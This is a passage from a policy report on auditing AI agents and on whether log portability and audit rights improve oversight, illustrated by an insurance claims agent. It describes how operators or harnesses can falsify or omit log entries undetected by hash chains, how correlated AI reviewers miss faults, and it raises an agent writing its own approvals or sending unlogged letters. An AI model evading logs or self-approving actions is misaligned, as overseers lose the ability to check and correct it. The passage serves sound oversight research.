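| 3 | 09:03, sends a refusal letter | 7c20 | e95b |

If somebody later edits entry 2 to name a different exclusion, its fingerprint changes to, say, 51d8. Entry 3 still contains 7c20, so the mismatch exposes the edit. Deleting entry 2 also creates a mismatch, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose fingerprint is a3f1.

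Cutting entry 3 off the end leaves no mismatch, since no later entry refers to it. Sharif therefore recommends ending each session with a closing entry that states the number of records. But whoever controls the log can write a new closing entry. That person can also edit entry 2, put its new fingerprint, 51d8, into entry 3, and recalculate entry 3's own fingerprint, which becomes, say, b07e, so that every link matches again. A digital signature stops strangers from doing this, but the holder of the signing key can sign the new version.

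To expose a rebuilt chain, another party must hold a checkpoint, which is a copy of an earlier fingerprint. If the insurer's auditor received e95b on the evening of the refusal, a chain that later ends in b07e cannot be the original. The checkpoint is easy to share because it is tiny and contains no readable information about the claimant. Sharif recommends storing each session's closing fingerprint in a separate system that only allows additions.

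Even a checkpoint can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If the agent sent a second letter without logging it, the three entries would still link correctly and the last fingerprint would still be e95b.

Privacy law can also require an operator to erase log entries. In Sharif's format, the operator answers an erasure request by replacing the entry with a stub that keeps the old fingerprint, and verification software accepts the break. An operator could misuse this to remove an awkward entry, but the stub would still show what kind of entry was deleted (a tool call, for example), when, and on what ground.

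### What happened when researchers kept a second record

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested these limits on software agents in *Hearsay*. An agent's log usually comes from its harness, the program that calls tools on the model's behalf. They added a hash chain to one harness's log and then made the harness falsify the log. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. Zhao's proofs assume that an operator may omit actions but never invents them, so they don't cover the inserted sentences.

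Logs can also be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the whole reply and requests a single call, and its log omits both the reply and the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason, though each looked complete and orderly. Such gaps were less common elsewhere. Researchers checked 365 unaltered records and found 33 that would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

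Careful reading did not reliably reveal tampering when Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and asked three AI models and a panel of people to spot the changes. One model flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the originals. Another flagged 85 percent of the altered records, but also 42 percent of the originals. The human panel, deciding by majority, flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the originals. These rates apply to careful tampering, because the researchers had refined the alterations until a strong model could not tell them from the originals side by side. The logs did help the AI models find software faults. They named the fault in 74 to 91 percent of runs with the log, compared with 17 percent or less from the final code alone. An unverified log is therefore useful for diagnosis, even if it is weak evidence in a dispute.

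Detection improved greatly when the log could be compared with a second record. The researchers' test environment kept its own ledger, outside the harness, of the traffic with the model and the processes that ran. Checking the log and the ledger against each other revealed both missing and invented entries. On runs for which the researchers had set the rules in advance, this check caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. All the tasks involved software, and insurance records may be harder to match.

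None of the 16 agent frameworks examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. An AI model assessed the frameworks from their source code, and a model from another company gave the same verdict on 15 of the 16.

For the claims agent, the best source of a second record depends on who runs the software. If the insurer's software calls the model through an API, the insurer writes the log and the provider may hold a separate copy of every call. In one set of runs, the model provider's copy matched the researchers' ledger byte for byte. A duty to export that copy would let an auditor check the insurer's log, unless the provider had already deleted the copy under a zero-retention arrangement. If the provider hosts the whole agent, an export contains only the provider's own account, so the auditor needs records from the insurer's mailing system or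 bank.

### The candidate formats

Several groups have proposed common formats for agent records, and some have submitted theirs as Internet-Drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. An Internet-Draft is a non-binding working document that anyone can submit, and it lapses after six months unless someone renews it.

The two most detailed drafts make nearly opposite choices. Sharif's draft requires eleven fields in every entry, including the time, the agent's software version, the type of action and its outcome, but makes the model's name optional. To protect privacy, it excludes raw inputs and outputs and records tool parameters only as fingerprints. An auditor could see that the claims agent queried the policy database, but not which clause it requested, unless the insurer also gave access to a separate store of raw data.

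Birkholz and colleagues' log format can hold messages, tool inputs and reasoning in full. It requires the model's name but not the time of each entry. A provider may encrypt the reasoning, and an auditor then needs the provider's help to read it. In slides for the IETF's 125th meeting, Birkholz and colleagues advertised cryptographic proof that recorded behaviour equals actual behaviour. They are more cautious in their August 2026 draft, which states that a signature does not guarantee that the contents are true and that an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries.

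Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common connector between AI applications and outside systems. Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, calls MCP the de facto standard and criticizes it for lacking built-in tracing and logging standards. In the July 2026 version, the MCP project deprecated the protocol's own logging feature and pointed developers mainly to OpenTelemetry (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It also removed sessions, so an auditor can no longer group an agent's calls by a session number supplied by the protocol.

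The same version makes other parts of an audit easier. It standardizes the names of the identifiers used to trace a tool call from one system to the next. It also requires requests sent over the web to name the tool in a header, so a gateway can record which tool an agent called without opening the message, which makes a second record easier to keep. But the header leaves out the arguments, so a log built from headers alone would show that the agent sent a letter but not to whom.

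OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give common names to items such as the model and the tool call, so the same software can read traces from different vendors. Engineers use these traces mainly to find slow or failing steps. The conventions don't specify who should write the trace, and in practice the agent's operator usually does.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is the draft closest to Zhao's conditions, though it describes an arrangement of records more than a file format. The user's software, the agent and the outside service would each write their own records and link them through shared identifiers. In the draft's example, a user asks for a cheap flight, three companies' agents handle the booking, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. With linked records, the user could find out which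 agent was at fault. The draft also lets each agent's operator run its own record store, which Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge requires more trust in that operator. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a meeting session on the subject, but the request was declined on 6 July.

| Format | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
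| OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI | Common names for trace data | Voluntary industry convention |
| Model Context Protocol | Connection between agents and tools | Current version dated 28 July; voluntary |
| Agent Audit Trail | Hash-chained log entries | Individual Internet-Draft; due to lapse on 29 September unless renewed |
| Verifiable Agent Conversation Records | Signed transcripts | Individual Internet-Draft; revised on 31 August |
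| Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions | Linked records from user, agent and service | Individual Internet-Draft; expires on 11 March 2027 |
| AI Identity Management System | Agent identity and permissions, with minimum audit fields | Internet-Draft of an IETF working group; September |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging by AI systems | Final draft, at stage 50.20 since 28 August |
| prEN 18229-1 | European standard for logging | Under approval on 29 September |

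An IETF working group has adopted the AI Identity Management System, so it is further along there than the individual drafts. It requires tamper-evident audit records, but Zhao points out that the minimum fields include the action requested and not its arguments, such as a recipient. The two formal standards at the bottom of the table are the most likely basis for a mandate. The European one could matter most because, under the AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duties.

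### Grading the audit as well as the log

The auditor of a sound log may still be badly placed to judge it. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade the audit itself from 0 to 3 on three scales. The principal scale covers who controls the auditor. A system that reviews itself scores 0, and an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays scores 3. The substrate scale measures how many components, such as the model or the hosting, the auditor's own AI tools share with the audited system. On the evidence scale, the provider's own logs score 1, signed records with an outside witness score 2, and records from hardware that can prove which code produced them score 3. The whole audit receives the lowest of the three grades, because an adversary can attack the weakest point.

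The protocol has seven steps. The auditor lists the components of both systems, maps who pays and instructs whom, compares the underlying technology, grades each record, and tests the agent's behaviour. A named human then signs the opinion, and the three grades appear beside it in the report. If either side hides which model it uses, the substrate grade cannot exceed 1.

The substrate scale covers a risk that ordinary rules on auditor independence ignore. If the insurer's testing firm uses the same model as the claims agent to review refusals, both may misread the gradual-damage exclusion in the same way. Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps little. With *n* reviewers whose errors have correlation ρ, the number of effectively independent opinions is

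n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

At a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred reviewers are worth slightly less than two independent ones.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many of the faults missed by an audited agent different audits would catch. For an internal team that uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs, they assume that 90 percent of the second agent's misses are shared with the first. The team then catches 9.9 percent of the faults that leave a trace in those logs. They also assume that the team reports 60 percent of what it catches, so it reports 5.9 percent of these faults. With other plausible assumptions, that figure ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 percent, and none of these numbers comes from a real audit. Their result is more robust for a regulator-appointed auditor that uses entirely different technology but has only the provider's logs. This auditor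 catches none of the cases in which an operator rewrote the log, because Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that rewriting leaves no trace in such logs.

A high evidence grade doesn't show how much a record covers. Software that stops reading a long file partway can produce a valid signature for the part it read. Anthropic's transcripts, which by default cut each tool result to 10,000 bytes, could have the same problem if somebody signed them after the cut. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what it left out and why.

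### What a common format would cure

A common format with shared identifiers and a single time format would let the insurer join the logs of the photo-assessment tool, the claims agent and the payment agent without writing a converter for each. A mandate would also help if it required the fields auditors need: the model version, the arguments of each tool call, the grant behind each approval, and a note of anything cut or deleted. The existing drafts make some of these fields optional or reduce them to fingerprints, so a law that required only "a recognised format" could leave the insurer without the clause or the model version it needs.

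Exporting a log would not correct its omissions or false entries. A log missing forty refusals would load into the auditor's software without an error message, and an approval that the agent wrote for itself would still be labelled as an approval. Tidy files might even make matters worse, since the AI readers tested by Dai and colleagues already overrated their evidence. The share of evidence they described as corroborated was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the researchers' labels supported.

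A log format with a hash chain can help reveal later rewriting, but only if someone sends the chain's latest fingerprint to an outside party. Continuous transfer would partly serve the same purpose, because a customer that receives entries as they happen holds copies the provider can't change. A court or claimant would have less reason than the customer to trust those copies, since the customer could alter them. If the provider signed the entries and lodged each day's final fingerprint with a third party, neither the provider nor the customer could rewrite them unnoticed.

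To catch events that never reached the log, Zhao recommends that standards name a second writer for every class of consequential action, require regular comparison of the two records, and limit the second record to the fields needed for the comparison. For the claims agent, the insurer's mailing system could record the claim number, date and fingerprint of each refusal letter. An auditor could then compare those records with the provider's export and look for refusals that appear in only one.

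## Would easier switching make customers better overseers?

Comparing a provider's export with the mailing system's records takes staff time, and a locked-in insurer may not bother, because it can do little with what it finds. In a formal model that Burnat and Davidson published in July 2026, easier switching makes the customer monitor more and the provider prevent more harm. The effect is limited, though, and it disappears when the customer has no stake in the harm.

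### How the model works

The model has one provider, one customer, and a regulator that penalises the provider when evidence of harm exists. The provider first chooses its auditability *t* (how easily others can obtain evidence about the system) and its mitigation *e* (how much it does to prevent harm). The customer sees both choices, buys the system if auditability reaches a required minimum *t̄*, and then decides how much to monitor it, *m*.

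Harm has probability θ without mitigation and θ − *e* with it. The chance of obtaining usable evidence is

p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm),

where α and β measure how strongly auditability and monitoring raise that chance. Both have diminishing returns. Once the customer has bought the system, the provider's payoff is

B − kₜt²/2 − kₑe²/2 − λF(θ − e)(p + Δ).

*B* is the benefit of the sale. The next two terms are the costs of auditability and mitigation, which rise faster the more the provider does. The last term is the expected penalty, scaled by λF. Δ is the extra exposure from independent audits, which the provider cannot reduce by limiting its own auditability. Since *p* + Δ can exceed 1, it is an index of exposure and not strictly a probability.

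The customer's payoff is

V − I − kₘm²/2 − κ(θ − e)(1 − δp/(1 + s)).

Here *V* is the value of the system, *I* is the cost of integrating it, and the third term is the cost of monitoring. If harm occurs, the customer loses κ. With evidence it can recover a fraction δ of that loss, but the switching cost *s* reduces the fraction to δ/(1 + *s*). A customer with *s* = 1 recovers half as much as one with no switching cost, and a customer with *s* = 9 recovers a tenth as much.

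Three conditions describe the equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its choice. The simplest is *t* = *t̄*. The provider meets the minimum and stops there, because further auditability costs money and makes penalties more likely. The customer's choice satisfies

kₘm = κ(θ − e) × δ/(1 + s) × β exp(−αt̄ − βm).

The left side is the cost of a little more monitoring, and the right side is what the customer expects to recover because of it. A higher switching cost shrinks the right side, so the customer monitors less. The provider's mitigation is

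e = (λF/kₑ) × [1 − exp(−αt̄ − βm)/(1 + βm) + Δ],

up to a ceiling of θ, where no harm remains. The bracket measures how much exposure the provider escapes by mitigating a little more. It is larger than *p* + Δ whenever the customer monitors, because mitigation also gives the customer less reason to monitor, which makes any remaining harm less likely to come to light.

Burnat and Davidson use the term "proxy compliance" for an equilibrium in which the provider meets the visible minimum but does less to mitigate harm than would be best for society. As lock-in grows, harm increases while the provider's paperwork looks the same.

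No customer in the model ever leaves, so the provider never loses a sale over poor mitigation. The formula δ/(1 + *s*) is an assumption about how lock-in weakens a customer's leverage. Monitoring affects the provider only by producing evidence that can lead to a penalty. If λF were zero, the provider would not mitigate at all, however easy switching became, so customer leverage in this model still depends on a regulator.

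### A numerical example

Burnat and Davidson set θ to 0.6, the auditability minimum to 0.2, and every other parameter except *s* and Δ to 1. With these values, preventing all harm is best for society. The table includes their three cases and two more that follow from the same equations: free switching, and audit rights with high lock-in.

| Setting | Switching cost *s* | Audit exposure Δ | Monitoring *m* | Mitigation *e* | Expected harm |
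|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Portability | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Free switching | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Portability and strong audit rights | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Audit rights with high lock-in | 9 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1 more than triples monitoring and lowers expected harm by about 27 percent. But even when switching is free, more than half of the harm produced by high lock-in remains. Part of the reason is that monitoring leads the provider to mitigate more, which leaves the customer with less to recover and less reason to keep monitoring.

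The switching cost does not affect how much audit exposure is needed to make the provider prevent all harm. If the provider prevents all harm, the customer has nothing to recover and stops monitoring, and the switching cost matters only through monitoring. Mitigation has to reach 0.6. The auditability minimum supplies 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 0.18, so audits must supply the remaining 0.42. In the combined case Δ is 1, more than twice that, so portability contributes nothing to the result.

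Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not calibrate them to any market. Audit rights are the strongest single intervention in the model, but it omits what audits cost and how hard they are to arrange. With high lock-in, a Δ of about 0.11 lowers harm as much as cutting *s* from 9 to 1. Nobody knows which change would be easier to achieve, because neither quantity has a real-world unit.

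### What logging, portability and audit duties change

A logging duty raises the minimum level of auditability. Because the provider does no more than the minimum, the rule determines how auditable the system is. In the example, raising *t̄* from 0.2 to 0.5 while *s* stays at 9 lowers expected harm from 0.37 to 0.19. This assumes that the logs produce usable evidence, and a log that only the provider controls may not.

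Portability lowers *s*. Burnat and Davidson take it to mean compatible interfaces, exportable material and a realistic chance for the customer to put the contract out to tender again. Exported logs could help with re-tendering, because the insurer could run last year's claims through a rival's agent and compare the decisions before committing. Logs in a standard format would also make monitoring cheaper, which lowers *k*ₘ.

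Audit rights raise Δ if the auditors are independent and somebody enforces their findings. Burnat and Davidson's closest legal example is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives vetted researchers access to data from very large platforms. They warn that audits can become another form of proxy compliance when auditors and companies share an interest in looking rigorous, and audits like that add little to Δ.

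The model also covers two duties that don't depend on the customer. Mandatory incident reporting increases the provider's exposure if the regulator receives reports it can act on. Liability for the harm itself increases exposure even when ordinary detection is weak. EU law does not go that far. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025, and although the revised Product Liability Directive covers software, claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link.

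### When the customer has little reason to look

The customer's stake in the harm, its possible recourse, its switching cost and its monitoring cost affect mitigation only through a single ratio:

κδ / (kₘ(1 + s)).

The high lock-in case has a ratio of 0.1. Any other combination with that ratio has the same expected harm, 0.37, even if the customer can leave freely. The ratio therefore shows how much of portability's benefit remains when other assumptions fail.

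The example sets κ at 1, so the customer bears the whole harm, but in the burst-pipe case the householder bears most of it. If the insurer bore only a tenth of the harm and could switch at no cost, expected harm would be 0.37 again. If wrongful refusals saved the insurer as much as they cost it, κ would be zero and the insurer would not monitor, so harm would stay at 0.42 whatever the switching cost. A regulator that fined insurers for wrongful refusals would raise κ and so make portability more useful.

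Customers may also care more about price or convenience than about safety. An insurer that ignores part of its exposure behaves as if κ were smaller. Price competition, which the model leaves out, could make matters worse. If the insurer's purchasing department compares agents by cost per claim, easier switching rewards a provider that cuts back on testing and charges less.

The threat to leave is also weak if the rivals are no safer. Several companies may sell claims agents built on the same underlying model, all with the same tendency to misread the gradual-damage exclusion. The insurer could then switch at no cost but would gain nothing, which amounts to a low δ. Burnat and Davidson's model has a single provider, so it takes the quality of the alternatives as given.

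Costly monitoring has the same effect as lock-in. Making monitoring ten times as expensive cancels the benefit of moving from *s* = 9 to free switching. Log mandates could help by making monitoring cheaper. A format that cut monitoring costs to a fifth would lower expected harm from 0.37 to 0.27, even if leaving became no easier. Burnat and Davidson therefore expect portability to help most in sectors where customers are heavily exposed to harm and already have good monitoring tools.

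Monitoring uses resources, so portability does not always improve welfare in the model. In the example, monitoring costs only about 0.005, while harm falls by 0.10. But a hundred insurers that use the same agent might each pay to look for the same fault, while a single auditor with access to the underlying AI model could look for it once.

The model also gives customers an advantage by assuming that they observe mitigation before they decide how much to monitor. Monitoring then provides proof of a risk they already understand, whereas the insurer in the burst-pipe case didn't know that anything was wrong.

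### How easier switching could backfire

A provider that fears losing customers may have less money, or less reason, to invest in safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one provider that sells a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run chatbots. Only the firms pay for safety accidents. The provider recovers its safety spending through access fees negotiated separately with each firm. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the provider may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit.

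In Tsoy's model, a provider with less bargaining power never invests more in safety and sometimes invests less. Easier switching would presumably reduce that power, although his main model has no second provider to switch to. When customers do their own safety training, they make up the difference and total safety investment doesn't fall. It can fall when they leave all of that work to the provider, as a small insurer with no engineers might. Neither model settles the question. Burnat and Davidson leave out the fees that could reward a safer provider. Tsoy assumes in his main analysis that the provider faces no direct liability or loss of reputation, and his measure of market welfare leaves out consumers' losses from accidents.

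Older economic research suggests that lock-in may be less bad for customers than it looks. *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, a short survey by Klemperer (2005), describes "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing, in which sellers offer low prices to win customers and raise them once the customers are locked in. In the simplest models, the early bargain fully compensates customers for the later high price. Dube, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, found that switching costs can lower prices even in the long run. In a model in *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs*, they also lower prices once firms are of similar size, which implies that policymakers should worry about switching costs only in concentrated markets.

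Klemperer nevertheless concluded that in most models, switching costs raise sellers' profits and lower welfare. *Coordination and Lock-In*, his longer survey with Joseph Farrell, accepts that competition to win customers before lock-in can be fiercer than competition between compatible products. In one case, Viard's *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* found that AT&T and MCI cut prices after toll-free numbers became portable.

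This literature is relevant to oversight mainly because it explains why the insurer's bargaining position weakens once it signs a contract. Before signing, the insurer can ask for logs, audit rights and notice of updates, and a provider eager to win the contract may agree. Klemperer's argument depends on sellers not committing themselves to all future prices and qualities. This condition fits AI contracts, which can hardly specify how an agent will treat every kind of claim after every update. An introductory discount might compensate the insurer for a later decline in quality, but the householder gets no share of the discount.

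Easy exit can also reduce complaints. If the insurers that check most carefully leave first, the provider loses the customers most likely to tell it what went wrong, and the remaining customers may never hear about the fault. Shareholders face a similar choice between pressing managers to improve and selling their shares. Back, Li and Ljungqvist used three independent sources of variation in how easily investors could trade a company's shares, and found that large shareholders intervened less when selling was easier. By contrast, Knowledge at Wharton's *The Choice between Voice and Exit* reports work by Edmans and colleagues on how the threat of a large sale can itself push managers to improve.

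The comparison supports both effects but applies imperfectly to AI. A large sale of shares lowers a price that everyone can see, whereas an insurer can change AI providers without outsiders learning why. A portability rule would do more for oversight if customers that left because of a safety fault also had to report the fault to a regulator.

### How locked in are AI customers?

Many companies now use more than one model, but few divide their work evenly. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used company-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and found that the share of firms using several models in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of those firms sent more than 90 percent of their usage to one model, which suggests they were experimenting with the others. Nearly all the widely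 used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so a firm using two models may still have depended on one developer.

Demirer and colleagues found much more movement on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one interface. None of the ten most used models in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year. Some of this turnover came from customers upgrading to a newer model from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one for one, with little effect on OpenAI's and Google's leading models. OpenRouter's customers are also disproportionately young companies that have chosen a service designed for easy switching, so they probably show how mobile customers can be and are a poor guide to how readily an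 insurer would switch.

Larger companies seem to add providers more often than they replace them. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that only 11 percent of teams changed provider in a year, while the share of enterprises using three or more model families rose from 68 to 81 percent over roughly the same period. JPMorgan built its internal AI portal, which serves more than 200,000 employees, so that it could move between outside models. The 11 percent figure is hard to interpret on its own, since customers may stay because they are satisfied or because they can't easily leave.

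Technical tools already do some of what an interoperability mandate would do. A routing gateway connects a company's software to several providers, so engineers don't have to rewrite the software for each one. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) says such tools may lower switching costs over time, but expects lock-in to persist where a product depends on one model's features, context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or fine-tuning pipeline.

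The evidence from prices is less clear. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter between May and September 2025 in which closed models, whose developers control access, handled about 80 percent of usage. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (the units of text for which providers charge), compared with $0.23 for open models that reached about 90 percent of their performance. The paper presents this as evidence of switching costs. But changing models on OpenRouter is technically easy, so much of the gap probably has another cause. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences in quality, or that users may worry about privacy, reputation and support. If that is right, portability alone wouldn't make these customers move.

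Consumers appear freer to switch than companies, at least when they start a new conversation. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 people. The 170 active users who gave complete answers used an average of 2.83 chat services, and only 17.6 percent used just one. *Beyond Benchmarks* interprets this as a sign of low switching costs, but a person can use three services and still find it hard to give up the one that holds their history.

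An insurer's position is probably closer to that of the large companies. A gateway could redirect requests from the insurer's agent within a day, but the insurer would still have to adjust its instructions, repeat any fine-tuning and test the new agent on thousands of old claims. Portable logs would help most with the testing.

None of these studies measured whether customers that can leave more easily also monitor their providers more closely. Burnat and Davidson propose using provider migrations and interoperability mandates to test whether monitoring and repairs increase once lock-in falls. Such a study would have to separate the effect of easier switching from differences between sectors in risk and monitoring capacity.

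## What did phone number portability and open banking change?

Phone number portability and open banking mandates have been in place long enough for economists to measure their effects. Phone prices usually fell by a few percent, and open banking attracted new lenders and investment. The studies measured prices, entry and switching, but not whether anyone caught more misconduct.

### Phone numbers: lower prices, unevenly shared

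Before May 1993, the three digits after 800 in a US toll-free number identified the carrier, so a business that changed carrier lost a number it had printed in its catalogues and advertisements. Viard studied 219 contracts that AT&T filed between 1990 and 1994 for bundles of phone services for large businesses. The average price of calls in these contracts fell by 4.4 percent after numbers became portable. Toll-free calls made up only about 31 percent of the average contract, so he estimated that toll-free prices fell by about 14 percent. Prices in contracts without toll-free calls did not change significantly, so a general fall in phone prices probably doesn't explain the result.

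Prices started to fall soon after the Federal Communications Commission, the US phone regulator, decided in 1991 to require the new system. The Commission also let customers cancel contracts of this kind once portability began. The average contract lasted 3.7 years, so many businesses would otherwise have had to wait before they could take their numbers to another carrier. An insurer halfway through a long contract for its claims agent would face the same delay in switching, even if its logs were portable.

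US mobile numbers became portable in November 2003. Park (2011), in *The economic impact of wireless number portability*, found that heavy users gained most. Prices fell by 0.97 percent, or 19 cents a month, for plans with the fewest minutes, by 4.84 percent for medium plans, and by 6.81 percent for the largest. Viard similarly found that AT&T's margins fell more on larger contracts. If AI markets behave the same way, large insurers will benefit more from a mandate than small ones.

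Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu (2025), in *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition*, re-examined the US mobile market and estimated that prices fell by an average of 5.4 percent, or about $130 over a two-year contract. The estimate drops to 2.1 percent without the first two months and the last month of their 18-month sample. Number portability began in every US market on the same day, so they had no unaffected market for comparison, and the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

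Their findings on quality bear more directly on oversight. Verizon had the best network ratings and AT&T the worst, and both cut prices by nearly the same percentage. Verizon's average market share then rose by 1.3 percentage points, while AT&T's fell by 4.2. Customers who had put up with a poor network to keep their number apparently left once they could take it with them. This is an example of the leverage route, although a dropped call is much easier to notice than a misread policy exclusion.

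*The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare* (Cho, Ferreira and Telang, 2013) used quarterly data from 47 operators in 15 EU countries between 1999 and 2006. It estimated that portability lowered prices by at least 4.15 percent and was worth at least €2.15 per person per quarter. That was about 15 percent of the growth in consumer benefit over the period, so most of the improvement had other causes.

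In *Price Competition with Reduced Consumer Switching Costs*, Shi, Chiang and Rhee (2006) studied Hong Kong, where mobile numbers became portable in March 1999. Prices fell, but portability may have sped up market concentration. Carriers charged less for calls within their own network, so customers who were free to move had a good reason to join the largest carrier. An AI provider could create a similar incentive by making its agents work best with its own tools.

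*The Impact of Telecommunication* (2022) found no significant reduction in retail prices in a selection of African countries.

### Why slow transfers achieved little

Part of the variation comes from how quickly carriers had to move a number. Lyons (2010), in *Measuring the effects of mobile number portability on service prices*, compared 30 countries between 1999 and 2006. Prices fell by about 8 to 9 percent after roughly a year, and by 12 to 15 percent in the long run, where the official target was five days or less. He found no significant effect where the target was longer. Governments that insisted on fast transfers may also have promoted competition in other ways, so speed may not explain the whole price drop.

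UK customers' behaviour also suggests that speed matters. Transfers there originally took 25 days on average, and a study that Lyons cites found that only 12 percent of residential customers who switched kept their number. When the average fell to five days, that share rose to about 18 percent, and the share among businesses rose from about half to 80 percent. In the US, where a central database coordinated requests and both carriers had to take part, a transfer typically took two to three hours.

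High fees also discouraged people. A comparison of six countries, which Lyons also cites, found that charges below a fifth of a customer's average monthly bill did little to deter transfers, and that free transfers were no more popular than cheap ones. Lyons could not include fees in his own analysis because too few countries published them.

Portability also left other switching costs in place. A business with a portable toll-free number still had to negotiate a new contract and run two systems during the changeover. According to another study that Lyons describes, mobile portability in South Korea cut average switching costs by more than 35 percent, but prices kept falling at about the same rate as before.

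Korea's 35 percent reduction in switching costs is far smaller than the one in Burnat and Davidson's model of AI oversight, where the example of portability cuts the switching cost from 9 to 1, or almost 90 percent. In the same model, a 35 percent reduction, from 9 to 5.85, would lower expected harm by less than 5 percent. The model's units are arbitrary, so this is a rough comparison and not a forecast for AI.

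### How open banking works

Open banking is closer than phone number portability to what an auditor of an agent would need, because it lets data flow repeatedly while the customer stays with the bank. Number portability transfers a number only once, when the customer leaves a carrier.

Suppose a shop owner wants a loan from a fintech, a technology company that offers financial services. She agrees to share her account history, and her bank confirms that the request is genuine. The lender's software then collects her transactions through the bank's API. In the UK, the lender must have government authorisation, the bank must take part, and the bank cannot charge the lender for the data. *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, 2021) describes these as common features of open banking rules around the world. Many rules also let an authorised company make payments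 from the account.

The older method is screen scraping, in which the customer gives a company her bank password and its software logs in as her. This is less secure and often fails. One financial app reported a median connection success rate of 44 percent in mid-2023 for Canadian banks it reached through Yodlee, a large data aggregator.

By October 2021, 49 of the 168 countries that Babina and colleagues examined had adopted their main open banking policies. Among countries that had decided the relevant policy, 88 percent required banks to share data, but only 39 percent had a regulator that set technical specifications. European rules typically covered only transaction accounts, while rules elsewhere usually covered more.

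### More lenders, though not for everyone

Investors responded quickly to open banking. Babina and colleagues compared venture capital investment before and after countries adopted it, using 21 countries with good data. The number of fintech deals rose by about 36 percent, and the money invested more than doubled. For the median country, that meant about seven more deals and $125 million more invested each year. Investment increased in payments, consumer finance and several other fields, but not in cryptocurrency, where bank data is of little use. These figures reflect what investors expected to be profitable and don't measure whether customers benefited.

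A UK rule for business lending offers a cleaner test. From 2017, the nine largest banks had to share data about their small business customers with other lenders if the customer agreed. The rule applied only to firms with annual sales below £25 million, so Babina and colleagues could compare firms above and below that limit. Each year, about 5.3 percent of firms in the sample borrowed from a new lender. The rule raised that share by 1.36 percentage points for eligible firms, mostly through lenders that were not banks, and interest expenses fell for firms that found such lenders. The effect appeared only among customers of the nine banks.

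However, only firms that had borrowed before benefited. Others were no more likely to find a lender, perhaps because the data helped lenders pick out customers who already looked safe. Portable logs could have the same bias, making it easier for an insurer with a long, tidy record of its claims to get competing offers than for one that had barely used an AI agent.

Consumer use of open banking has grown in the UK. In a February 2020 survey by the UK's financial regulator, about 13 percent of respondents said they used open banking services, excluding those who didn't know. Open Banking Limited, which maintains the UK standard, counted more than 15 million users in July 2025.

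Australia had a very different experience with its Consumer Data Right, which first applied to the four largest banks in July 2020. A 2024 review by the consulting firm Accenture, commissioned by the Australian Banking Association, estimated that banks had spent about A$1.5 billion on the scheme. Only 0.31 percent of bank customers had an active sharing arrangement at the end of 2023. The banks had an interest in showing that the scheme cost too much, but even a much lower cost would be hard to justify when so few customers used it.

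Australia's scheme had accredited recipients, technical standards and regulators with power to enforce it, so good rules evidently do not guarantee that customers will use a scheme. One likely reason for the low uptake is that in its first years the scheme let other companies read account data but not make payments, which gave customers fewer reasons to sign up. A log mandate could fail in the same way if providers built expensive export systems and few customers had the staff or software to examine the logs.

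### When sharing data hurts the people it describes

Data sharing can also weaken competition if it widens the gap in how accurately lenders judge borrowers. *Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2022) models a bank and a fintech that compete to lend, each with an imperfect test of whether an applicant will repay. A lender may win a customer only because its rival saw a bad sign and held back, a problem economists call the winner's curse. The problem is worse for the lender with the less accurate test, so it sometimes refuses applicants who passed. Its rival then faces less competition and can charge more.

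Before open banking, the bank can better judge whether an applicant will repay because it can see the applicant's account. If shared data brings the fintech roughly level, the two compete harder and at least the safer borrowers gain. But if the fintech also has better software, shared data could put it so far ahead that the bank competes less aggressively, leaving the market with a stronger dominant lender than before.

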